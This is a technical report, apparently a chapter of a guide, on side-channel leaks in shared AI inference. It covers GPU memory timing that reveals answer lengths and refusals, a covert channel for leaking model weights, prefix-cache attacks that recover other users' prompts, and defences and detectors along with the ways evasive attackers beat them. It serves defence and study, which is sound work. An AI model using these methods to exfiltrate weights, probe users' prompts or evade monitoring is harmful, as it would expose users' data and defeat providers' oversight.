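| Model | Rank correlation for answer length | Balanced accuracy for refusals |
|---|---|---|
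| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion weights | 0.95 to 0.998 | 95.5% on the smallest; 65% and 82% in two of three runs on the largest |
| Mistral-7B | 0.997 | No usable signal |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.959 | Unreliable |

Correctly guessing that the model refused a request reveals that another tenant sent something against the model's rules, as the model applied them. But the 95.5% figure comes from 44 prompts to a very small model. Mistral refused only two of the 22 prompts that should have triggered a refusal, so its timing revealed nothing. Llama took 90 to 120 seconds longer to answer than to refuse, but the attack failed to separate the requests in two of three runs and did no better than chance in the third.

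The length results also come from favourable conditions, because Song and colleagues set the length of each answer themselves. When the model could stop on its own, with a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. On most models, a much simpler measure of how busy the victim was sorted answers into short, medium and long just as well.

Two cooperating programs can use the same delays as a covert channel. The sender writes to many pages for a 1 and pauses for a 0. At 20 bits a second, a 512-bit test message arrived without errors, and a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds to send. Later tests at this speed had error rates of 1% to 2%. At a 1% error rate, the key would arrive intact about 8% of the time. Sending it three times and taking the majority value for each bit would raise this to about 93%, but would take 38 seconds.

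The channel becomes unreliable at higher speeds because the sender's traffic slows the receiver's measurements to about 340 a second. That leaves 17 measurements per bit at 20 bits a second, but only about three at 100 bits a second. At that higher speed, 9% of the bits were wrong. At 20 bits a second, the company's 400-gigabyte model would take about 5,000 years to leak.

### Where the attack fails

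The attacker has to work out where each answer begins and ends, and often gets this wrong. In tests on the three larger models, the full attack succeeded in six of nine fresh runs. In the other three, it merged several requests or split single requests. With only nine runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

The attack also works only when requests arrive one at a time, at least a couple of seconds apart. When the gap was one second or less, the attack merged neighbouring answers. When the victim worked on two answers at once, the attack detected only two periods of activity in a test of 60 requests. A busy service that batches the clinic's and the law firm's requests would therefore reveal little about either.

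The host's memory must also be under load before the attacker can recover lengths or refusals. If the server is quiet, the attacker can create this load. In one test, doing so let the attacker detect the victim's activity in all 30 periods, up from none. The timing program did not measurably slow the victim, but the provider can observe the resources used by the extra load.

The most reassuring result comes from ordinary production software. Song and colleagues ran a seven-billion-parameter model on vLLM with LMCache, which moves the key–value cache to the host's memory, and tried four ways to make the model leak. They even sent it 48 requests at once, which pushed its writes to a peak of 8.5 gigabytes a second. In every test, the attacker did no better than chance at telling activity from idleness.

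This is probably because LMCache sends data in short bursts. In a separate test with artificial traffic, Song and colleagues detected a continuous stream at 50 gigabytes a second, but not the same stream sent in short bursts with long pauses. The bursts also carried much less data on average, so it is unclear how much the pauses themselves protected the victim. SGLang, another serving program, did leak when it kept part of a model's weights in the host's memory and wrote steadily at about six gigabytes a second, though this test used a different server.

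Song and colleagues suggest that the channel needs average writes of more than about two gigabytes a second, but a provider can't rely on staying below that rate to prevent leaks. On their workstation, the attacker could detect the activity of a model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote less than one gigabyte a second, although the signal was too weak to reveal the length of its answers.

### Separate memory controllers and flattened memory use

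Placing tenants on different memory controllers removes almost all of the signal. In the two-socket test, it reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. The provider has to keep both the tenant's GPU and its host memory on the intended socket. According to Red Hat, hypervisors place a virtual machine on the same socket as its GPU for speed, so tenants whose GPUs are on different sockets may already have this protection.

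This separation can leave hardware idle. Suppose the company's server has four GPUs on each socket, and the company runs three copies of the model on two GPUs each. Two copies fill the first socket and the third takes half of the second. The stranger's two GPUs would then share a memory controller with the third copy. To separate them, the company would have to give up that copy, or the data centre's owner would have to leave the other two GPUs unused.

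The other defence, footprint flattening, leaves the tenants where they are and hides how much memory the victim uses. The victim touches extra pages so that a small task uses as much memory as a large one. Song and colleagues tested this against an attacker who retrained on the disguised traffic:

| Memory used to disguise the task | Attacker's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| 64 megabytes | 70% |
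| 256 megabytes | 47% |

With 256 megabytes of cover, the attacker did no better than guessing. That is a tiny part of a large server's memory, but the victim has to keep accessing it, which uses memory bandwidth. Song and colleagues did not measure how much this would slow a real service, or how much separating tenants by controller would reduce performance.

Flattening may work less well for language models than it did in the test. There, it hid the size of a task, but the attacks on answer length and refusals measure how long the activity lasts. To hide the duration too, the victim would probably have to keep up the extra traffic between answers, which would add more overhead. Separate controllers avoid this problem because the attacker cannot detect the activity at all.

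Switching off the IOMMU also stopped the signal on the workstation, but would be a poor defence because it could let attackers take over the server with Rowhammer attacks such as GeForge. Restricting performance counters would not help, because the attacker times only its own reads.

Song and colleagues found the channel on three machines with two generations of NVIDIA GPUs. When they published, they had not yet tested other manufacturers' hardware and were still planning to notify hardware and cloud companies. Until those companies respond, a tenant whose model relies on offloading can ask for a separate memory controller or pay more to reserve the whole server.

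## Leaks between users of one serving system

An attacker can also spy on a hosted model's users without running any code on the model's hardware. In the running example, the clinic and the law firm are ordinary customers who send prompts to the same serving software. If the law firm sends a prompt that begins the same way as one of the clinic's, the software may reuse work it did for the clinic and answer sooner. Someone at the law firm can then infer from the faster answer what the clinic sent.

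### Why a repeated opening gets a faster answer

The prefix cache stores the serving software's intermediate results from earlier prompts. A token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a new prompt can reuse an earlier prompt's results only up to the first token that differs.

Many applications send the same long instructions with every request, so they save a lot this way. On its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store an opening and usually a tenth of the normal price each time a later request reuses it. Over ten requests, the shared opening therefore costs $1.25+9\times0.1=2.15$ times the normal price of processing it once, instead of ten times.

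Reuse also shortens the time to first token, the wait between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this wait for a model with seven billion weights on an NVIDIA A100. The wait was 149.6 milliseconds when an opening of 2,119 tokens was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was in the cache.

### What a fast reply reveals

Suppose a spy at the law firm has a copy of a 2,119-token report and suspects that another customer has been asking the model about it. He can check by sending the report himself and timing the response. On Addagada's server, an answer that starts after about 33 milliseconds means someone recently sent the same text, and one that starts after about 150 milliseconds means nobody did. He doesn't learn who sent it unless the text reveals it. Only his first measurement is useful, because his own request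 puts the report in the cache. To try again, he has to wait until the software deletes it or send enough unrelated requests to push it out.

It is harder to discover a single unknown word. In Addagada's measurements, each cached token saved about

$$\frac{149.6-32.8}{2{,}119}\approx0.055\text{ milliseconds}.$$

Sixteen more matching tokens would save about 0.9 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays can easily hide. An attacker can detect a correct guess much more easily if the secret comes before text they already know, because a correct guess then makes that text match too. If 1,000 tokens of standard instructions follow a patient's name, guessing the name correctly saves about 55 milliseconds.

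The gap also depends on the server. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that it grows with the size of the model and the length of the shared opening, and shrinks with faster GPUs. On a busy server, requests wait so long in the queue that cached and uncached openings become nearly indistinguishable.

### Published attacks

Three attacks established the danger. PromptPeek appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, while *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* and *InputSnatch* date from 2024. The attacker is an ordinary customer who can choose prompts and observe the responses, and may use a language model to suggest likely guesses. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, compiled the reported results:

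| Attack | Success rate | Requests per recovered token |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | 99% for users' inputs, 98% for templates, 95% for whole prompts | 148 to 306 |
| Early Bird | 89% | About 113 |
| InputSnatch | 43% to 100% across 13 areas of law | Not reported |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the attackers start with different knowledge and try to recover different things. Addagada also reports 100% for Early Bird instead of 89%. The InputSnatch figures in the table come from a cache that matches prompts by meaning. Addagada reports that InputSnatch recovered 62% of diseases but only 13.5% of symptom descriptions against prefix caches under realistic limits on time and request rates.

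*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tests Early Bird, InputSnatch and a newer attack, OptiLeak, under the same conditions. Each of the 500 victim prompts contained shared instructions followed by a patient's name and medical condition.

| Victim's model | Early Bird, one token | InputSnatch, name and condition | OptiLeak, one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion weights | 6.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
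| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion weights | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The first two attacks rely on small differences in response time, so they fail on the smallest model. OptiLeak uses the order in which answers arrive. The serving program SGLang can prioritise the request with the longest cached match, so the attacker sends up to 50 guesses together and sees which is answered first. The test setup favoured the attacker because the server handled one request at a time and its cache could match a single additional token.

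Many servers cache results in larger units. vLLM stores them in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker has to guess a whole block correctly before seeing any difference. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a block has about $10^{83}$ possible contents, far too many to try.

Addagada points out that this protection disappears when a prompt follows a known template. If the only unknown part of a block is an eight-digit account number, there are at most $10^8$ possibilities. Instead of searching, an attacker with a list of patients could test each name to find out which ones the clinic recently asked about. Addagada counts one request per name, but that is realistic only if a correct name changes the response time enough to detect with a single request.

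### The 2025 audit and providers' changes

In 2025, researchers audited commercial APIs with statistical tests of response times and found caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. An auditor can test for such sharing by sending a long random prompt from one account and then timing the same prompt from another.

The audit's timings also indicated that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only Transformer, a type in which each token's results depend only on earlier tokens. OpenAI had not previously disclosed this.

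The large providers now keep customers' caches apart, according to Pennas and colleagues. OpenAI separates them by organisation, Azure OpenAI by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. Anthropic recently switched from separating them by organisation to separating them by workspace, a unit within an organisation. After researchers registered the leak as a security vulnerability, vLLM added an optional setting to separate caches, but by default all users still share one cache.

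Separating caches by organisation protects the clinic and the law firm from each other if each has its own account, but not if both use a product whose maker sends every customer's requests through one account. OpenAI therefore lets developers assign each of their customers a separate cache key, which it says helps prevent "cache-hit probing". An attacker with direct API access in the same organisation may not need to time responses, because OpenAI reports how many tokens of each request came from the cache.

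For its newer models, OpenAI also caches the opening of a prompt only if it has at least 1,024 tokens, and a match can end only at certain points, such as the end of a message. An attacker would therefore have to guess a complete message correctly, which prevents most attacks that guess a prompt word by word. An attacker who knows a template could still test whether someone had filled it in with a particular name.

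### A separate cache for each customer

The usual way to separate caches is to add a secret value, called a salt, to the calculation that labels stored blocks. Each block's label depends on the label before it, so a different salt at the start changes every label that follows. Two customers with different salts can then send identical prompts without matching each other's entries. In Yan and Zhang's tests, separate caches cut the success rate of all three attacks to 1% or less.

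Separate caches delay responses more when different users' prompts often begin with the same text. Chu and colleagues measured a 9% reuse rate between users in one set of conversations and 63% in a collection of varied tasks. Separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion.

Separate caches also cost more. Suppose a software company serves 100 clinics through OpenAI, and each clinic sends ten requests with the same long instructions before the stored copy expires. The company pays about 101 times the normal price of processing the instructions once if the clinics share one key, and 215 times that price if each has its own. If each clinic sends only one request, the company pays about 11 times that price with a shared key and 125 times with separate keys.

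On a server near its limit, repeated work can cause long queues. Yan and Zhang had 64 harmless customers use one sensitive opening with the Llama model and measured the median time to first token:

| Defence | 8 requests a second | 16 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Separate caches | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
| Selective sharing | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |
| Added delay | 91 ms | 611 ms |

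Addagada proposes a faster version that adds the salt only where the private text begins. If 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens are public instructions, the server could still share those and would keep an estimated 93% of the time saved by full sharing. Addagada calculated this figure and has not tested the method on a real server. The provider would have to know exactly where the private text begins, and the method would not protect secret instructions.

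### Selective sharing

Chu and colleagues' SafeKV, first released in August 2025, tries to identify which stored blocks contain private information. Every new block starts as private. Simple rules screen for obvious patterns such as phone numbers, a small language model checks what the rules miss, and the main model classifies the hardest cases. Other customers can reuse a block only after it passes. These checks run in the background, so they delay sharing but not the answer.

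In conversations with DeepSeek-R1, SafeKV increased the time to first token by 34% over full sharing, while separate caches increased it by 118%. Across several models and workloads, SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as much text per second as separate caches did. The table above shows a less favourable case, in which everyone used the same sensitive opening and SafeKV had to isolate it for each customer.

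The benefit also depends on having spare hardware for the checks. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its published description and ran the small checking model on the same GPU as the main model. Each check took an average of 2.6 seconds, compared with the figure of about 0.12 seconds that Chu and colleagues had measured. Other customers could not reuse a block while it was being checked, and the software sometimes deleted the block before anyone else could reuse it.

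SafeKV can also fail to recognise private text. In tests by Pennas and colleagues, it protected about 97% of prompts that contained secrets, but it missed indirect clues, such as a sentence about picking up insulin every week.

CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, tracks which customers reuse text rather than analyzing what the text means. When a second customer reuses part of someone else's prompt, the system flags the last shared block. After that, other customers can reuse the text up to the flag but not the original customer's text beyond it. For example, if two clinics use the same template followed by different patients' names, a third customer can reuse the template but cannot test guesses at the names.

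CacheSolidarity delivered up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches. It protected about 96% of prompts with secrets. The exceptions are secrets in the first block and secrets that the attacker guesses correctly before anyone else has triggered the flag. A single unflagged guess is of little use for reconstructing an unknown name, but it may be enough to check whether a particular person is a patient. Pennas and colleagues recommend fully separate caches for anyone who needs complete protection.

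### Added delay

A provider can keep sharing the cache but delay fast answers so that they look uncached. Chu and colleagues object that uncached requests vary widely in speed, so hiding the difference requires long delays that cancel most of the benefit of caching. Delaying only the first token isn't enough. In Yan and Zhang's tests on the Llama model, a classifier using the gaps between later tokens still ranked a cached answer above an uncached one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

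The Mirage defence delays the entire answer by a constant amount, but only when someone appears to be probing. The GPU continues at full speed while a separate program holds back the finished tokens. On the Llama model, a customer's first request with a sensitive opening took 150 milliseconds, almost the same as without a defence. During an attack, the wait rose to 418 milliseconds. Delaying every sensitive request would have made everyone wait about that long.

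With Mirage, the three attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. The best classifiers could still detect a small signal, ranking cached answers above uncached ones 58% of the time on the Llama model and 63% on the DeepSeek model.

An attacker who waits between guesses is a greater concern. Mirage's record of past requests gradually fades, so waiting can avoid the delay. In an artificial test that cleared this record before each guess and kept the victim's text in the cache, the attacker succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% by chance. Yan and Zhang argue that a busy server would delete the victim's text during the wait, but that argument is weaker for services that keep text longer. OpenAI now offers a minimum cache lifetime of 12 hours, although it does not guarantee that every request in that time will be faster. An attacker who had to wait ten minutes between guesses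 could make about 72 guesses in 12 hours.

### Signs of probing in request logs

At Early Bird's rate of 113 requests per token, recovering a ten-token name and address takes about 1,130 requests. In the provider's logs, these requests share a long opening and differ only in the last few words. The attacker needs only the start of each answer, so the requests may also ask for very short outputs. Once a guess succeeds, all later guesses include it. Between guesses, the attacker may send bursts of unrelated text to clear the cache.

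Ordinary applications leave similar records. If the clinic's software writes 1,000 appointment reminders, it sends the same instructions 1,000 times with different names. A program that sorts emails into categories may request one-word answers. A record in which successful guesses grow step by step is more distinctive, but an attacker who only tests a list of complete names doesn't leave one. The attacker's requests are not extraction queries, so a detector that looks for unusual topics is unlikely to flag them.

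Mirage's detector counts how many different continuations follow a sensitive opening. In its standard setting, the first continuation passes without delay, and a second one soon afterwards triggers the delay. When Yan and Zhang applied a single limit to all customers combined, the detector wrongly delayed 93% of harmless requests. The harm was small, since the wait rose only from 25 to 87 milliseconds, but a provider could not use such alarms to justify banning anyone.

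In a simulation, setting a separate limit for each customer reduced the false positive rate to 0%, but the rate may be higher in practice. A doctor who quickly asks two different questions about the same record would exceed the limit. An ordinary conversation might also exceed it, because the software resends the whole conversation so far at each turn and Mirage treats any changed continuation as new.

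Separate limits also help attackers who control many accounts. Yan and Zhang make all anonymous users share one limit, but resellers can supply accounts that have passed identity checks. With 500 such accounts, an attacker could test 500 names without triggering a delay. To prevent this, the provider would first have to link the accounts to each other.

SafeKV also includes a detector that compares the number of different customers who reuse a block with the total number of reuses. Chu and colleagues give no false positive rate for it, and their paper is inconsistent about whether an unusually high ratio or a low one is suspicious.

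### Semantic caches, retrieval and agents

Some applications use a semantic cache, which stores complete answers and returns one when a new question has a similar meaning. The model doesn't run when there is a match, so the time difference is much larger, and was 70 to 450 milliseconds in Yan and Zhang's tests on 40 medical topics. Without a defence, the attacker could tell 99% of the time whether someone had asked about a particular topic, and could pick the right topic from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The attacker may also receive the answer the model wrote for the other customer.

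A salt does not solve this problem because the software matches similar meanings rather than identical labels. Addagada recommends a separate search index for each customer. Yan and Zhang adapted Mirage to slow down anyone who quickly asks about many different subjects. This made the attacks roughly as successful as guessing and delayed no harmless requests in two small test workloads. A legitimate customer who works through a list of diseases might still look like an attacker.

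An ordinary prefix cache can reveal which documents a retrieval system has looked up and added to another user's prompt. If a 2,000-token document comes straight after public instructions, anyone with a copy can test whether another user's question recently caused the system to retrieve it. At the speed Addagada measured, the difference in response time between a cached and an uncached document would be about 110 milliseconds. The test fails if the user's private question comes before the document, because the two prompts then no longer begin with the same text.

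Agents rely heavily on prefix caching because they resend their instructions and history at every step. To test a guess about text late in that history, an outsider would have to reproduce every earlier message and tool result exactly, so the instructions and the first documents are the easiest targets. A separate cache protects these from other customers, but not from someone on the same GPU. Fu and colleagues shared a GPU with an agent and inferred its approval rule without sharing its cache.

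## Detecting side-channel probing from hardware measurements

An attacker running on the spare GPUs sends no requests to the model, so he doesn't show up in the provider's request logs as someone probing a prefix cache would. To catch him, the provider has to look for side effects of his activity in the hardware. Researchers have worked on this for more than a decade, mostly on conventional processors. Their detectors usually do very well against standard attacks but much worse against attackers who try to hide.

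### Reading the counters

A processor can count dozens of kinds of event, but usually only four to eight at a time. A monitor tracks a few of them by reading the counters at regular intervals and comparing the readings with a baseline from normal operation. The most useful events are cache misses, which occur when a program needs data that the cache doesn't hold. An attacker who fills the cache to spy on another program pushes that program's data out, so the program has more misses than usual.

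Some detectors look for the signature of a known attack, such as a particular pattern of misses. They detect that attack reliably but may fail to detect a new one. Anomaly detectors flag any large departure from the baseline, so they can catch new attacks but also raise alarms when a harmless program changes its behaviour.

A provider also has to decide which programs to monitor. If it looks for suspicious programs, it has to measure every program on the machine, and the attacker controls the behaviour it measures. *CacheShield* (Briongos and Malagón, 2017) reports that CloudRadar, an early detector for cloud servers, needs three dedicated processor cores for this kind of monitoring. The CacheShield detector monitors only the program that needs protection. A tenant can run it without the provider's help if the tenant's virtual machine is allowed to read its own hardware counters.

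### CacheShield and CloudShield

Briongos and Malagón compared 30 counters and found that misses in the last-level cache, which all the processor's cores share, were by far the best evidence of an attack. Encrypting with AES, a common cipher, normally caused an average of 0.0002 of these misses, but 0.92 when an attacker was watching a single cache line. Decrypting with RSA, another cipher, normally caused about one miss, but about 2,600 under attack. These routines use so little data that once it is in the cache they have almost no misses, unless someone keeps removing it.

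CacheShield reads the number of misses every 100 microseconds and updates a score $g$:

$$g_{\text{new}}=\max\left(0,\;g_{\text{old}}+\ln\frac{m+1}{|m-\mu|+1}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of misses in the latest reading and $\mu$ is a running estimate of the average during an attack. If $\mu$ is 12, a reading with 12 misses adds 2.6 to the score, one with 6 leaves it unchanged, and one with 0 subtracts 2.6. The alarm threshold is ten times the largest possible step, or about 26, so a brief burst of misses does not trigger an alarm, but a millisecond of steady attack can.

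In tests with three ciphers and three kinds of cache attack, CacheShield detected every attack, in 3 to 13 milliseconds on average. It used less than 5% of the processor's time. It wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.4% of harmless runs alongside a program that streamed videos, but between 11% and 21% alongside one that constantly read and wrote memory. Briongos and Malagón consider such heavy memory use unlikely in a public cloud. It is more likely on an AI server, where programs move large amounts of data between the host and the GPUs.

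CacheShield is also better suited to monitoring the software that decrypts a model's weights than to monitoring the model. A large language model may read gigabytes of weights for each token, far more than any cache holds, so it constantly causes cache misses even when nobody is attacking. A detector for the model would have to find a small change in a cache-miss count that is already large and variable.

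*CloudShield* (He and Lee, 2021) aims to reduce false alarms. It trains a neural network on common cloud workloads to predict the next counter readings, then compares the network's prediction errors with those from normal operation. Subtracting the predictable part of the readings makes small anomalies easier to find. If the errors look unusual, CloudShield pauses the main workload and measures whatever is still running. It compares these measurements with those of known attacks and approved harmless programs. An anomaly that matches neither may be a new attack.

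This second check cut false alarms by up to 99.0%. CloudShield also took milliseconds to detect attacks such as Spectre, which makes a processor handle data it should not and recovers that data through the cache. But pausing the main workload at each anomaly would interrupt every customer's answer. The list of approved programs also helps little against the stranger, because he rents the hardware to run his own code, which the provider has no reason to have approved.

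### Kosasih's review of 48 detectors

*A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023) reviewed 48 papers on detecting cache attacks with performance counters. None properly assessed all four criteria in the table.

| Criterion | What the 48 papers did | What Kosasih expected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39 measured it; 9 did not | No false positives, which 6 achieved |
| Overhead | 31 measured it; 17 did not | A test program that competes with the detector for the same core, which 3 ensured |
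| Detection speed | 16 measured it; 15 gave only the interval between readings; 17 gave neither | The time to detect an attack, or how much of the attack is complete by then |
| Evasive attackers | 22 mentioned them; 26 did not | Tests against modified attacks, which 8 carried out |

The demand for no false positives is strict, and a provider could accept a few if its response did little harm. The other faults are harder to accept, and Kosasih built a detector called CacheGuardian-Sentinel to demonstrate them. It slowed a file-compression program by 3.4% when the two could run on separate cores, but by 51.7% when they had to share one. The slowdown was 17.2% when compression ran on all cores, which is a more realistic case for a busy server.

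The interval between readings was also a poor measure of detection speed. CacheGuardian-Sentinel read the counters every 100 milliseconds but took up to 300 milliseconds to detect an attack. Reading them every 10 milliseconds cut the detection time to 100 milliseconds, but the detector then missed 43% of attacks because each reading contained too little information.

Kosasih also tested how detectors cope with attacks disguised as normal activity. Researchers had published or supplied the code for 15 of the 48 detectors, but only two of those worked as intended, one by Payer from 2016 and one by Depoix and Altmeyer from 2018. The tests used Spectre and Flush+Reload, an attack that removes shared data from the cache and checks whether the victim loads it again.

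| Detector | Ordinary Spectre caught | Ordinary Flush+Reload caught | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | 73% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Depoix and Altmeyer | 100% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| CacheGuardian-Sentinel | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second detector's perfect score is worthless because it also flagged every harmless run of the comparison program. When trained on examples of the disguised attacks, CacheGuardian-Sentinel caught all of them but also flagged every harmless run, so its readings apparently contained nothing that reliably distinguished attacks from harmless runs.

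The disguise slowed the attack, which took about six minutes to recover nearly all of a decryption key with the lightest disguise and 18 hours with the heaviest. CacheGuardian-Sentinel detected neither version. A provider that replaced its keys every hour could stop the slower versions without detecting them, but not the fastest. Kosasih ran these tests on one small Intel computer with one harmless program, so they show that the three detectors can fail badly, but not that every detector must fail.

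### A detector that accepts false alarms

*Fight Hardware with Hardware* (Carnà, Ferracci and colleagues, 2022), one of the 48 papers, avoids several of the faults. It describes a detector built into the Linux kernel that checks every ordinary program without assuming which one is the attacker. Kosasih lists it among the three papers that measured overhead properly. It also reports how much of a secret an attacker could read before detection.

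The detector relies mainly on ratios between counters. When an ordinary program misses in the small first-level cache, the data is often in a larger one. An attacker who has removed the data from every level tends to miss in all of them. For example, a program looks more suspicious if 900 of its 1,000 first-level misses also miss in the last level than if 50 do. The detector adds a point to a program's score for each period with suspicious ratios and subtracts one for each normal period. It treats the program as a suspect when the score reaches a set limit.

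Carnà and colleagues tested the detector on five Intel processors, using 156 harmless programs and 100 that contained attacks, and it missed no attacks. But with a limit of one point it raised many false alarms, and on one processor it flagged more than half of the harmless programs. False alarms fell quickly as the limit rose, but attackers could read more of the secret before being detected. At three billion cycles a second, the shortest period lasts about a third of a millisecond, so a limit of 100 points gives an attacker at least 35 milliseconds.

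Carnà and colleagues expected errors, so they chose mild responses. The system can clear the cache before a suspect runs, move the suspect to a core that doesn't share a cache with the victim, or switch on security patches for that program alone. A wrongly suspected program becomes slower but keeps working. A cloud provider could similarly move a suspicious tenant to another server, which requires much weaker evidence than banning the tenant.

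Kosasih's table lists the paper by Carnà and colleagues among those that do not cover evasive attackers. This seems unfair, since they mixed their test attacks with harmless activity. But Kosasih did not test their detector against the disguised attacks that evaded the other detectors, so its perfect detection rate applies only to the attacks its developers chose.

### Reference traces on a GPU

GPU programs consist of many repeated kernels, which should make normal behaviour easier to describe. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses this regularity to check whether a trusted program is running as it should. It first records the program's counter readings in a secure setting, then compares later runs with these reference traces.

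Small delays add up, so a trace of a whole program would soon fall out of step with the reference. ShadowScope therefore inserts a short, recognisable operation before and after each kernel and compares the program one segment at a time. These markers can also include details such as the input size, so the checker can select the right reference. A segment matches if its correlation with the reference exceeds 0.8, and four mismatches in a row trigger an alarm.

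Almusaddar and colleagues tried four types of attack on two NVIDIA GPUs, a V100 and an RTX 4060. One, a buffer overflow, writes past the end of a block of memory to make the victim run the attacker's code. Another makes a neural network skip some of its layers. The other two access memory rapidly and repeatedly, one to flip bits (Rowhammer) and the other to slow down other programs.

| Attack | Average true positive rate | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate for one program |
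|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Skipped layers | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Memory slowdown | 100% | 4% | 12% |

The average detection rates are high, but they come from controlled tests on standard benchmarks and small image-recognition models. A language-model server changes its batch from one step to the next, so detecting probing there would probably require many more reference traces.

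None of the four attacks is a passive side channel, either. ShadowScope checks the behaviour of a trusted program, so it cannot identify a neighbour who times his own reads, since he doesn't change what the victim computes and may hardly affect its speed. ShadowScope also has to tolerate ordinary interference. When a harmless program ran on the same GPU, the average similarity between traces fell from 0.98 to 0.90, which Almusaddar and colleagues accept could already cause false alarms. Making the checker strict enough to detect such a neighbour would probably cause many more.

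ShadowScope+, a proposed hardware version, does the comparison inside the GPU. In a simulation of a GPU design from 2010, it slowed programs by an average of 4.6%, and by 9.2% in the worst case. A real version would require NVIDIA to change its chips.

### Why GPU counters are hard to use

GPU counters update slowly relative to the work they measure. Almusaddar and colleagues got fewer than 20 readings from some short kernels, which made the comparison with the reference unreliable and caused the worst false positive rates. The GPU also restricts which events a monitor can count together, and when several kernels run at once, their counts can mix.

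NVIDIA's profiling interface covers only kernels in the monitor's own context, the separate workspace the driver gives each program. A profiler attached to the company's model therefore cannot measure the stranger's program. More detailed tools are too slow for continuous use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for NVIDIA's kernel profiler, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes.

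Many providers also block tenants from reading the counters because the counters themselves leak information, as NVBleed demonstrated for the links between GPUs. They can do this by reserving the counters for administrators, which is the default on the machines Song and colleagues used. Tenants then cannot run a detector like CacheShield on their own programs and must rely on the provider's monitoring.

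### Power, memory traffic and timing

Operators can collect coarser measurements with almost no slowdown. NVIDIA GPUs report power draw, temperature, utilisation, memory use, clock speeds and PCIe traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such values once a second on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to detect whether a GPU was training an AI model. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, with a false positive rate of 3.06%.

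That rate is still high for continuous monitoring. If a provider checked each GPU every 30 seconds, it would make 2,880 checks per GPU a day and get about 88 false alarms from each one that never trained anything. Detection also became less reliable when someone who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked tried to hide the training. The improved classifier caught between 43% and 87% of these attempts when the hiding method was new to it.

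A classifier like this could help the company notice an intruder using servers for training that should only be answering customers. It was not designed to detect probing, and one reading a second is far too slow to follow it. If the GPU switches between tenants every two milliseconds, about 500 switches occur between readings.

Power readings can reveal some more aggressive attacks. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports measurements from an NVIDIA L40S GPU. Training and a Rowhammer attack both kept its processors fully occupied, but training drew 349 watts and Rowhammer only 237, because Rowhammer spends much of its time waiting for memory. A simulated cryptocurrency miner drew 87 watts while the GPU reported no utilisation.

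The same experiments included a program that copied data out of the GPU. It drew less power than an idle GPU but sent an average of 603 kilobytes a second over PCIe, fast enough to move the company's 400-gigabyte model in about eight days. That combination is easy to notice on a GPU doing little else. On a server busy answering customers, the power draw would look normal and ordinary traffic could hide the transfer.

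More frequent or more direct measurements may help. *Bit2Watt* (2026) studies an attack that manipulates a GPU's power use to disturb the power supply. Readings from ordinary cloud and data-centre equipment had only limited success in detecting the attack, while dedicated physical sensors did substantially better. A provider would have to install such sensors, and they might not detect a passive spy, who has no reason to disturb the power supply.

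Timing can also serve as a measurement. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, run small test computations and measure how contention changes their speed, without relying on the GPU's own counters. A provider could use the same method to check for unexpected load on a shared resource, though the timings would not show the load's purpose.

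A simpler check is to measure the sensitive model's response time, which requires no hardware counters. This could reveal an attack as disruptive as Fu and colleagues' but would miss Song and colleagues' timing program.

### Repeated launches

A provider may have a better chance of noticing an attacker before the probing begins. The attacker needs to run a program on the same server as the target, and one way to do that is to keep launching virtual machines until one lands on that server. The provider's scheduler records each launch, so the provider can check for repeated launches without access to the hardware.

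If the provider places each new virtual machine at random on one of 1,000 servers, an attacker trying to share a server with one target would need 1,000 launches on average and would probably close most of the machines within minutes. Companies whose traffic rises and falls also launch and close many machines, but they usually keep them long enough to do some work. An attacker could split the launches among 100 accounts, so that each makes only about ten. The provider would then have to link the accounts to detect the attack, as it does with distillers.

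## Rules for which workloads may share hardware

An attacker on shared hardware who only times his own memory reads may never show up in the provider's measurements, so the provider also has to decide in advance whose workloads may share that hardware. Stricter rules prevent more leaks but usually leave more hardware idle. The rules work only if the scheduler, the software that chooses where each job runs, applies them every time.

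### From a shared GPU to a separate network

The table lists six possible rules, from loosest to strictest.

| Rule for the sensitive model | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared GPU, separate memory addresses | Ordinary reads of another tenant's memory | Delays from shared caches and turns, leftover data, Rowhammer |
| Own GPU partition | Most contention for processors, caches and memory | Leaks through parts that partitions still share, such as the driver or the power supply |
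| Own GPU | Contention inside the chip | Delays on GPU links, PCIe switches and the host's memory; flaws in the hypervisor |
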